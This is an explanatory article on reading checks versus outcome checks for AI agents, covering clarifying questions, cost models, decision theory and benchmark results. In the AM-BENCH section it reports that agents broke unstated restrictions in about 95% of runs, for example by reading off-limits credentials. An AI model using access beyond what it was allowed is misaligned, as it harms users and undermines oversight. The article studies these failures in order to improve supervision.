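# Checking how an AI understood a task versus checking whether its result is right

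## What it means to check a model's reading of a task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by acting through software, for example by querying databases, editing files, running code and sending messages. It chooses each action based on what the previous one returned. To be useful, the agent has to work out what the person who set the task wants. Its *reading* of the task is this interpretation, plus whatever it assumes about details the request leaves out. A person or another model can judge the reading (a *reading check*) or judge whether the finished result is right (an *outcome check*). People who supervise AI systems have limited time for either kind of check.

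*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a company asks for a quarterly report. The agent spends 30 actions building a table on calendar quarters before it detects that the user meant fiscal quarters. If the company's fiscal year starts in July, its first quarter runs from July to September, and a table with January to March under "Q1" covers the wrong months. Gulati and colleagues note that one clarifying question at the second step could have prevented the wasted work.

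### Misreading and execution error

An agent can make this mistake even if it finds the right sales records, converts the currencies properly and adds up every column correctly. The mistake is a *misreading*, which means the agent pursued a task other than the one the user intended. Suppose instead that the agent knows the user wants fiscal quarters and starts the first one in July, but counts the September invoices twice. That is an *execution error*, because the agent had the right task and did it wrongly. A single report can contain both kinds of error.

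A wrong guess about a request does not always matter. If the company's financial year matches the calendar year, an agent that never considered which one the user meant still delivers the right table. The tasks that Gulati and colleagues use fall into three classes: those where a gap in the request makes the agent fail outright, those where it leads to a valid output that the user did not intend, and those where it does no harm.

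Valid but unintended outputs, such as the calendar-quarter table, are hard to catch by checking results. A reviewer who recomputes the totals will find them correct. To reject the table, the reviewer has to know which quarters the user meant, and that can't be worked out from the figures. Similarly, a user who confirms that the agent is working on fiscal quarters still doesn't know whether it handled the September invoices correctly.

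Researchers who classify agents' failures draw a similar line, though not in quite the same place. *AgentRx* (2026), which diagnoses failures from the records of agents' runs, has a category for agents that misunderstand the user's intent and so pursue the wrong objective. It separates these cases from ones where the user left out specific information the agent needed, such as a date or an account number, and from ones where the agent reasons wrongly about what a tool returned. The fiscal-quarter report is hard to place in this scheme because the user did leave something out, but the agent filled the gap and carried on. Misreading covers both wrongly filled gaps and misunderstood instructions, since either way the agent ends up doing the wrong task. The two call for different remedies, because an agent can ask about a gap it notices but sees no reason to ask about a plain instruction it has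 misunderstood.

*FAMA* (2026), a framework for agents that use tools on a user's behalf, lists several ways an agent can misread the user's intent: taking the phrasing too literally, overlooking what the user implied, or inventing a task the user never set. It separately lists agents that fail to extract the right information from a tool's output and agents that lose track of part of the request and stop early. If the agent in the example understood "fiscal quarters" but mistook one column of dates for another, it made an execution error, because it misread the data rather than the request.

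Most requests leave something out, but a request is *underspecified* only if the right result depends on the missing part. Gulati and colleagues use four kinds of missing information from LHAW, an earlier benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). The *goal* is missing if the deliverable is unclear, for example if the user could want either a spreadsheet or a two-page memo. The *input* is missing if the user has not said which data to use. A *constraint* is a rule or threshold, such as excluding orders under a certain value. *Context* is background knowledge of the field or the organization. The company's July start looks most like missing context, although it arguably changes the deliverable and so belongs under the goal.

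### Four ways to expose a reading

An outsider cannot check a reading that stays implicit in the agent's behavior. A model can make its reading explicit in four common ways, each of which leaves something out.

With a *clarifying question*, the model asks the user to fill a gap or choose between readings, as in "Do you mean fiscal or calendar quarters?" The user sees one point on which the model is unsure, and often the alternatives it is considering, but not the assumptions it didn't question. An agent might ask which file format the user prefers and then assume calendar quarters without asking. Because the question was sensible, the user could easily conclude that the agent had understood the rest of the task.

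A *restatement* puts the whole request into the model's own words. It covers more of the request than a question does, but it can be accurate without being helpful. "You would like a report of this year's sales by quarter" is no help if it simply repeats the ambiguous word. Kathleen McKeown encountered this problem while building a component that paraphrased users' questions for CO-OP, a program that answered questions about a database. Her paper *Paraphrasing Questions Using Given and New Information* (1983) describes two risks: the paraphrase may repeat the original question exactly, or it may introduce a new ambiguity. Her example is "Which students read books on computers dating from the '60s?", where either the books or the computers could date from the 1960s. Her method breaks the question into clauses and reorders them, so that the user sees either "those computers date from the '60s"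 or "those books date from the '60s". If a question had no subordinate clauses or modifying phrases, the paraphrase could still be identical to the original.

CO-OP's paraphrases often opened with "Assuming that there are...", which told users what their own questions took for granted. With *stated assumptions*, the model similarly lists the choices it made where the request didn't specify one. For the quarterly report, it might write, "I used calendar quarters and dated each sale by its invoice," which tells the user directly how it read the request. But the model can list only the choices it recognized. If it assumes "quarterly" means calendar quarters without considering another meaning, it won't list that choice. Users may also miss the one assumption that matters in a long list.

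A *plan preview* shows the steps an agent intends to take, so that the user can approve or edit them before it acts. The user has to infer the agent's reading of the task from those steps, and some steps are too vague for that. "Group the sales by quarter" doesn't show which months the agent counts as Q1, whereas an attentive user could spot the mistake in "sum January to March as Q1". The user also has to be able to follow the plan. CO-OP could print its formal database query for people who knew the system, but McKeown thought a newcomer was unlikely to understand it, so the paraphraser used English. Plans also mix the agent's reading of the task with its method, so a reviewer may spend the whole time on whether step four is efficient and never ask whether the agent is building the right report.

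The way a system produces its restatement of a request also determines which mistakes the restatement can reveal. CO-OP paraphrased a question from its grammatical analysis, so the paraphrase would not have shown a mistake made at a later stage. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) reports that another early system, TQA, turned the finished query back into ordinary language to make sure that no intermediate stage had distorted the request. A language model's account of how it read a task has no such link to the actions that follow, so experiments are needed to find out whether agents do what they said they would do.

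### When the check happens and who makes it

A reading check can happen before the agent starts, while it is working, or after it has finished. A check at the start can prevent the whole loss, but some gaps are not yet visible then. For example, the agent might open the sales table and find that every sale has both an order date and an invoice date, which neither it nor the user had foreseen. A check during the work can deal with such discoveries, but it interrupts someone. After the work is done, a reader can still infer the agent's reading from the result, for instance from a column headed "Q1 (January–March)". This is still a reading check if the reader is asking which task the agent carried out, not how well it did so. The agent has already taken the 30 actions by then, but the check may still stop the report from going to the board.

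The person who made the request is normally the best judge of what it meant, but other people or models can stand in. *AgentRx* has a checklist that asks whether the agent's goal matches the user's or whether the agent is "solving the wrong problem", and *FAMA* uses "judgment agents" to detect failures. A second model is cheap to run, and boredom doesn't affect its checks. But it works from the same words as the first, so unless it has another record of what the user wanted, it may well fill the gap in the same way. For example, if the user meant fiscal quarters by "quarterly" and both models assume calendar quarters, they will agree on the wrong reading.

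### From database queries to long-running agents

The idea of confirming a reading before acting on it goes back at least to the 1970s and Edgar F. Codd, the IBM researcher who originated the relational model of databases. Codd wanted people without training to be able to get information from a database. He argued in a 1974 paper, quoted in jpmonteiro's *Codd's Dream*, that these casual users should be free to say what they want in their native language, and that a system should not assume they remember anything from earlier sessions. Codd, Arnold and colleagues presented the resulting experimental system, Rendezvous, in *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (1978).

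Codd's Rendezvous system took a user's question in English, clarified it through dialogue, and restated it in English by fitting the user's information into ready-made templates. Templeton and Burger, in *Problems in Natural-Language Interface to DSMS with Examples from EUFID* (1983), say Rendezvous was distinctive because it sent no query to the database until the user was satisfied with its interpretation. McKeown, who names Codd's work as a precedent for her own, gives two reasons for such a step. It catches mistakes before a possibly lengthy search begins, and it assures users that the system has answered the question they asked. This assurance is useful because, as Androutsopoulos and colleagues explain, a system may answer a different reading of the question from the one the user intended, and the user may find it hard to tell.

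Thompson, Ross and colleagues, in *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases* (1983), objected that dialogues of the Rendezvous type make people read restatements of their own queries, which they have some trouble comparing with what they originally wrote. They proposed letting users build each sentence from menus, so that nobody could enter a question the system was unable to process. Questions built this way could still be ambiguous. A user could ask for courses that are prerequisites of courses in computer science "and whose course credits is 3", which leaves open which courses carry the three credits. The system then had to show a menu of interpretations for the user to choose from.

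In most of these systems, the task was a single query that one or two sentences could fully describe. A wrong answer wasted some of the user's time. Mistakes are more serious in commands that change data, and *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too* (2009) recommends plain-language translations of insertions, deletions and updates as well as queries.

Agents may take hundreds of actions in sequence, and Gulati and colleagues describe how one wrong assumption near the beginning can lead to errors that nobody can undo. They expect the damage to depend on what is missing. An unclear goal affects almost everything the agent does afterwards, while a missing input affects only the steps that use that data. A missing constraint may go unnoticed until the agent has broken it. In the quarterly report, choosing the wrong quarters would affect the table, the charts, the commentary on the charts, and perhaps an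 email to the finance director. A one-sentence paraphrase can't cover all of that, and checking the finished product takes much more work than checking the answer to a query. Some current products address this with a plan mode, in which the agent proposes its steps and waits for approval.

Besides preventing wasted work, checking a model's reading of a task may help people supervise work they can't fully evaluate themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun, et al., 2022) defines *scalable oversight* as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Proposed methods include debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge, and critique, in which a model points out considerations that help a person evaluate another model's work. The paper proposes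 experiments with people who understand a task but lack some of the skills needed to do it, or to judge a model's performance of it, without help. A manager who asks an agent for a quarterly report may be in much the same position. She might be unable to audit the agent's database code, but she knows which quarters she meant.

The case for reading checks rests on the claims that they take less effort than checking results and that people are better at spotting a wrong reading than a wrong result. Confirming "fiscal quarters, starting in July" takes seconds, while auditing the table might take an afternoon. But the user has to confirm the reading on every task, including those the agent would have read correctly anyway, so whether this saves effort overall depends on how often agents misread tasks and how serious the consequences are. The second claim seems plausible where users know exactly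 what they want. It is less obvious where they haven't made up their minds, or where a restatement sounds so much like their own words that they approve it without thinking and the check catches nothing. Even a reliable reading check can only find misreadings, so its value also depends on how many of an agent's failures are misreadings.

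## When checking the reading costs less than checking the result

To work out when a reading check is worth the user's time, let *r* be the chance that the agent reads the task correctly, and *e* the chance that it does the work correctly given a correct reading. The result is right only if both happen, so the chance of success is *r* × *e*.

Now suppose the user checks the reading before the work begins. The check takes *c* minutes, catches a share *d* of misreadings, and saves *S* minutes of rework each time it catches one. Since the agent misreads a share 1 − *r* of tasks, the check pays for itself when

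(1 − *r*) × *d* × *S* > *c*

The numbers in this quarterly report example are illustrative. The agent reads 80% of such requests correctly (*r* = 0.8) and carries out 90% of those properly (*e* = 0.9). Confirming the quarters takes the user two minutes and catches 70% of misreadings, and she loses an hour if the report covers the wrong quarters. On average, the check saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 60 = 8.4 minutes. If the agent corrects every misreading she catches, it ends up with the right reading 94% of the time instead of 80%. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for an agent that rarely misreads requests.

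| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time the check saves | 8.4 minutes | 0.84 minutes |
| Time the check takes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Success without the check | 0.72 | 0.882 |
| Success with the check | 0.846 | 0.895 |
| Rework needed for the check to pay | over 14 minutes | over 143 minutes |

With the better agent, the check takes more time than it saves. Even a user who caught every misreading would save only 1.2 minutes per task, so paying closer attention wouldn't change that. But if a misreading wasted an eight-hour day, the same check would save 6.7 minutes on average, which would make it worthwhile. More capable agents may misread less often, but people also give them longer tasks, so it isn't obvious whether the check will become more or less worthwhile.

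The inequality doesn't contain *e* because a reading check doesn't prevent execution errors. Out of 100 reports from the weaker agent, 72 are right, 20 answer the wrong question and 8 answer the right question but contain execution errors. With the check, about 85 are right, 6 answer the wrong question and 9 contain execution errors. Execution errors increase slightly because more reports start from the right reading and can still go wrong afterwards. Even a perfect reading check couldn't raise the success rate above 0.9.

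Suppose an audit of the result takes 40 minutes and catches 70% of wrong reports of either kind, and the agent then fixes them. Success rises from 0.72 to 0.916, which is higher than any reading check could achieve here. But the audit takes twenty times as long as the reading check and comes after the agent has done the work. The reading check adds about six percentage points of success per minute of the user's time, compared with half a point for the audit. Assuming that the audit catches both kinds of error equally well also favors it, because an audit is less likely to catch misreadings than execution errors.

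The value of *d* is a guess. For a rough comparison from software engineering, *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. Those reviews look for every kind of defect, so the figure may not carry over to misreadings. The exact value of *d* hardly matters for the weaker agent, because the check is worthwhile if it catches more than one misreading in six. The calculation also leaves out users who talk an agent out of a correct reading, and any harm beyond rework, such as a board making a decision based on the wrong table.

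### The value of a question

Decision theorists have had a more general version of this calculation since the 1960s. The *value of information* is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from an answer, before subtracting the time, effort or money spent asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this concept to agents that must choose between asking the user a question and acting.

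The agent starts with a belief *b*, which gives a probability *b*(θ) to each thing θ that the user might want. The utility *U*(θ, *a*) measures how good action *a* is if the user wants θ. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*)

If it asks question *q* and receives answer *y*, its belief changes to *b_y*, and it can choose a different action. Averaging over the possible answers gives the value of the question:

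VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b_y*) − *V*(*b*)

The agent subtracts the cost of asking from each question's value and asks the best one if the remainder is positive. Otherwise it acts.

In the quarterly report example, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to calendar quarters and 0.2 to fiscal quarters, and a wrong table wastes 60 minutes. If the agent builds the calendar table without asking, the expected loss is 12 minutes. A reliable answer removes that loss, so it is worth 12 minutes, or 10 after subtracting the two minutes it takes to ask. An answer that reveals only 70% of misreadings is worth 8.4 minutes before subtracting the time to ask, which is the left side of the earlier inequality.

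A question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same action. If the company's fiscal year starts in January, asking whether the user means fiscal or calendar quarters is pointless, however unsure the agent is. Value of information therefore differs from *information gain*, which measures only how much an answer reduces uncertainty. An agent that maximizes information gain may ask questions whose answers make no difference to the work.

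In theory, if asking a question takes no time or effort, the answer can't make an agent worse off on average, because the agent could ignore it and act as it had planned. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, assigns the right probabilities to the possible answers, and picks the best action from a fixed set. Language models only approximate these conditions.

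Experiments by Dong and colleagues show what happens when the approximation is poor. They tested their method on a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a patient earned 10. With the same penalty per question, the agent rightly kept asking for longer about the patients. When the penalty was 0.05 points, the method scored 5.01 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 3.65 for the best of the rival rules, which the researchers had tuned by trying nine settings. But when the penalty was 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. With accurate estimates, the agent would have asked nothing, so it probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

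### An agent that can also wait for a correction

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a method called REVOIR, which also lets the agent act on its best guess and have the user correct it. With a correction such as "no, I meant fiscal quarters," the user checks the agent's reading after the work is done.

In the question-answering version, REVOIR works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become weights that sum to one.
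2. The model drafts five possible questions. For each one, it simulates the answer a user would give under each hypothesis, updates the weights, and estimates how good its response would then be.
3. It estimates the value of responding immediately. If the user is able to correct a response, this includes the value of a second attempt, minus the cost of the correction.
4. It asks the best question only if asking comes out ahead of responding.

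A word budget accounts for the user's effort. Messages within the budget carry no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rises with length, and at twice the budget it equals the value of a perfect answer.

The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a *simulated user*, a language model that knows the intended meaning and replies to the agent. They graded answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619. REVOIR scored 0.553 with an average of 5.6 clarifying questions, closing a little under half of the gap. A version that maximized information gain asked up to nine questions and never passed 0.540.

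REVOIR's lead over simpler methods was less clear, and its main advantage was that it asked fewer questions. An ordinary agent that reasoned in words before each step scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, while REVOIR on a tight budget scored 0.537 with 1.9. Running the ordinary agent 20 times and selecting among the outputs scored 0.564, the best of any method without access to the answer, but took more computation.

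The savings were larger on ADAPT, a benchmark of simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it hadn't seen. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

When users could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and also needed fewer questions and corrections in total. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections, while the information-gain version scored 0.58 with 6.9. In the cost model, *S* is small here because a wrong paragraph wastes little work, so showing the user an answer often takes less effort than asking about it. Other agents didn't adjust in this way. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to reason before acting, asked very few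 questions when given more time to think, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that it spent the extra effort composing its answer.

These results depend on a user who recognizes a wrong answer. The simulated user was given the intended meaning, and human annotators agreed with its decisions to accept or reject answers in 72 of 89 cases. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly for what it lets the agent ask next.

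### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Averages are a poor guide when a single mistake can't be undone. If an agent deletes the only copy of the sales records, saving time on the next hundred reports won't make up for it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask for help in such settings. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of its chances at each step, and the paper compares this with the mentor's chance.

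They prove that if the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps, then in some situations it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find it in another. An agent that rarely asks never learns about most regions, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough steps the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls towards zero.

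Gulati and colleagues cite this work as proof that agents must ask on a fixed share of steps, however long they run, or risk catastrophe. That is true in general, but not when the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough for standard methods to learn. For that case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose extra risk and rate of asking both fall to zero. It mostly acts on what it has learned, occasionally asks at random, and always asks when a situation is too far from those in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

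The rate of questions can fall very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed limit on questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million steps would allow about 100,000 questions when *n* is 1 and about 720,000 when *n* is 10. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that must also perform well at a task where some actions can't be undone.

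Both positive results assume that advice about one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. Their guarantees are also relative to the mentor's performance, so they mean little if the mentor is careless. The similarity assumption is a problem for catching misreadings, because two companies can send an identical request for a quarterly report and mean different months. Unless the agent's description of the situation includes the company's fiscal calendar, the second request looks familiar and the agent doesn't ask. Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar therefore protects better against new situations than against familiar words with a different meaning.

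### Whether early correction is really cheaper

The cost model assumes that an early check saves substantial rework. Software engineers have long believed that catching mistakes early in requirements, the statements of what a program should do, has a similar benefit. Boehm and Basili write that finding and fixing a problem after delivery costs "often 100 times" as much as doing so during requirements and design. They add that the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and that a good architecture can reduce it in large ones by confining most fixes to small modules.

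Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the evidence for this belief and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their defects and working time. For requirements mistakes, the median time to find and fix one was 13 minutes in a requirements review, 33 minutes when developers tested the combined parts of the program, and 24 minutes in tests of the whole system. The times varied so much that these differences weren't statistically significant. The slowest tenth of fixes took at least 42 minutes in review and at least 126 in system tests, which is a wider gap but still far from a hundredfold.

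This is good evidence against a universal law, but it doesn't rule out late fixes that take a lot of work. The projects were mostly short (the median was about two months), and all used the same development process, which requires reviews at every stage. The data also stop before delivery, where the highest ratios come from. Menzies and colleagues mention that engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, but without raw data that anyone could check. However, Boehm's older figures showed a fortyfold increase even before delivery, and the newer projects showed nothing like that.

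An agent's misreading can also be a bigger mistake than a typical requirements defect. Most of the logged defects took minutes to fix in a program otherwise worth keeping, whereas a report built on the wrong quarters may need redoing from the first table. Gulati and colleagues propose that a clarification is worth at most its initial value multiplied by the share of work that doesn't yet depend on a guess. If half the agent's actions so far depend on which quarters the user meant, an answer that would have saved an hour at the start now saves at most 30 minutes. They measured a steep decline in value for missing goals in particular, but their formula assumes that nobody can undo the work already done, which is true of a sent email but not of a table the agent can rebuild.

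If the agent redoes the report while the user works on something else, she loses only the time it takes to spot the problem and explain it. With *S* at five minutes, the two-minute check saves only 0.7 minutes on average, even with the agent that misreads one request in five. Some needs become clear only when there is something to look at, and Boehm and Basili warn against treating all the resulting changes as avoidable defects. A user who hasn't thought about which quarters she wants may decide when she sees the first table. But easy rework helps only if she notices that the table is wrong.

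## Benchmarks that hide part of the request and let the model ask

The quarterly report example used made-up figures for how often an agent misreads a request and how much a question helps, but benchmarks can measure the second. Researchers start with a task that has a complete description and a reliable test of the result. They remove part of the description and give that part to a simulated user, who reveals it only if the agent asks. The agent attempts the task with the full request, with the incomplete request and nobody to ask, and with the incomplete request and the simulated user. The same test scores every attempt, so researchers can measure how much success drops when information is missing and any improvement when the agent can ask for it.

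These experiments can't show how often real requests have such gaps, because the researchers created the gaps themselves.

### What agents lose and recover

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. One version states everything the agent needs. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. They ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and tool use, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the intended task and obeys its restrictions, including any the request left out.

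| Problem with the request | Finished the task | Obeyed restrictions | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
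| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents rarely finished the intended task when the goal was missing. When a constraint was missing, they finished as often as usual but broke a rule in about 95% of runs. The researchers had deliberately made forbidden tools available, so violations are probably rarer in ordinary work. But they can be hard to spot in the result. In the permissions task, an agent can set every permission correctly after reading credentials that were off limits. To catch this, a reviewer would have to know the rule and read the log of the agent's actions.

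Huang and colleagues did not have anyone answer the agents' questions in this experiment. They assumed that whenever an agent asked something, an answer would have raised its success rate to the level it reached with the full request. Even under this generous assumption, questions would rescue only 3.2% of the runs with a missing constraint, because agents rarely asked about constraints. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full requests but the lowest average rates with incomplete ones, so an agent's success with full requests is a poor guide to its success with incomplete ones.

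*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gives the user a much more active role. It adapts 75 programming tasks so that a simulated developer begins with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and adds requirements over several messages. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start and 26.7% when they emerged in conversation. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 21.3% to 18.8%. The experiment didn't test agents on the vague request alone, so it doesn't show how much the conversation helped.

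It does show that an agent can learn what the user wants and still fail. By the end, the code from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 appeared to address more than 90% of the users' goals on average, yet most of it failed the final tests. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label why 287 runs failed. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misinterpretations and bad assumptions about 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement.

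Forgotten requirements fall between misreadings and execution errors, because the agent received the instruction but then worked as if it hadn't. Confirming the agent's understanding of the task at the start wouldn't prevent this when the requirement arrives later, but restating all the requirements just before the agent submits its work might.

LHAW, the benchmark that supplied the four kinds of missing information, contains 285 incomplete versions of long agent tasks. Gulati and colleagues reran 84 of them, drawn from three older benchmarks. On two of the three, missing goal information lowered success by 37 to 40 percentage points. They report that in LHAW's own results, GPT-5.2 asked too much and gained the least per question, while Gemini models asked too little. Another benchmark, HiL-Bench, penalizes agents for asking needlessly and for failing to ask when they should.

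Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the three-way comparison most clearly in *Ambig-SWE*. They used GPT-4o to shorten 500 reports of software problems and gave the originals to a simulated user who could answer the agents' questions. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages overstate what the questions recovered, because an agent that asks nothing also solves some of the tasks. The shortened reports also contained less code and fewer error messages than naturally vague reports usually do.

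### Noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer

Ambig-SWE separately tests whether an agent notices that information is missing, asks a question that elicits it, and changes its work in response to the answer. An agent that recovers little of the performance lost to the missing information may have failed at any of these three skills.

The models in Ambig-SWE mostly asked nothing unless the prompt encouraged questions. When prompts told them to ask if necessary, Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished complete from incomplete reports with 89% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with 84%, but none of the other models did well. Newer models don't ask often either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On information tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus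 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked in total were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest weren't about any requirement.

Even a useful answer may not change what the agent does. In Ambig-SWE, agents could ask the simulated user which files needed changing. After Qwen 3 Coder received the file locations, it still searched the code for them, which was wasted effort. It solved 52.4% of the tasks where it obtained this information and 55.4% of those where it didn't. The two groups contained different tasks, so this small gap doesn't prove that the answers did harm.

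### When the answer arrives

The timing of an answer also matters. In symbols, the limit that Gulati and colleagues place on the value of a late answer is

VOI_d(*t*) ≤ VOI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(*t*))

Here *d* is the kind of information missing, *t* is the point in the run when the answer arrives, and C_d(*t*) is the share of actions taken by then that depend on the missing information. The researchers expected C_d(*t*) to rise faster when the missing information was a goal than when it was an input.

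To test this, they chose when each agent got the missing information instead of letting it ask. They first measured how many actions each agent needed with the full request. Then they gave the agent the incomplete request and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They also ran each agent with the full request, and with the incomplete request and no clarification. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all 84 task variants and DeepSeek V3.2 on some of them, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

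Each model had three attempts at each variant under each condition. Each score below is the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs.

| Missing information | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
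| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal restored almost all the lost success if it arrived 10% of the way through the run, after the first or second action. An answer at 30% gave only a quarter of that benefit. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file but the models assumed JSON. By the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions and start again, and by 90% all three had finished the file in the wrong format.

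Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information stays useful until about halfway through a run. On MCP-Atlas, however, answering 30% or 50% of the way through gave scores only 0.03 above the score with no answer, so most of the benefit came from answering at the start. Early answers helped less for inputs than for goals, perhaps because agents can find some inputs themselves, for example by searching a database for the right table.

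The paper's abstract also states that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but its results don't support this. On MCP-Atlas, agents that received input information 90% of the way through the task did score lower than those that received no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, even the latest answers helped considerably, likely in part because an agent can rewrite its code. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, so small differences could be chance. The third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, showed no clear pattern, partly because its office tasks were so hard that agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with the full request.

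The researchers then let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany tasks. They warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which would be late to ask about a missing goal. GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as whether to use fiscal or calendar Q1 data, while Claude's were broader. Claude still succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although differences in their other abilities could explain the gap.

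### Training and prompting models to ask well

Developers could train a model to ask by rewarding it whenever the finished task succeeds, but this is slow and doesn't show which question helped. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, instead reward questions for having properties that tend to make them useful. Their model, CLARITI, asks all its questions about a software problem before a separate agent starts on the repair. They built it in three steps:

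1. They worked out which details matter most. They ran the repair agent on 700 incomplete problem reports and estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success, using Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among several factors. Error information contributed most, followed by details of how to implement the fix. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the ranking is tentative.
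2. They trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on 3,000 examples of incomplete reports with suitable questions.
3. They improved it with reinforcement learning on another 1,000 reports. Each set of questions received four scores: the share whose answers weren't already in the report, the share that weren't generic or repetitive, the share that the full report could answer, and the average importance of the information requested, based on step 1. The reward was the average of the four scores, but a set that did too badly on one score got no reward at all.

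The scoring first checks whether the short report already answers a question, and gives no credit if it does. If it skipped this check, the model could earn credit without learning anything, because the full report can always answer such a question too.

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports from other software projects. A simulated user took its answers from the full reports.

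| Source of questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
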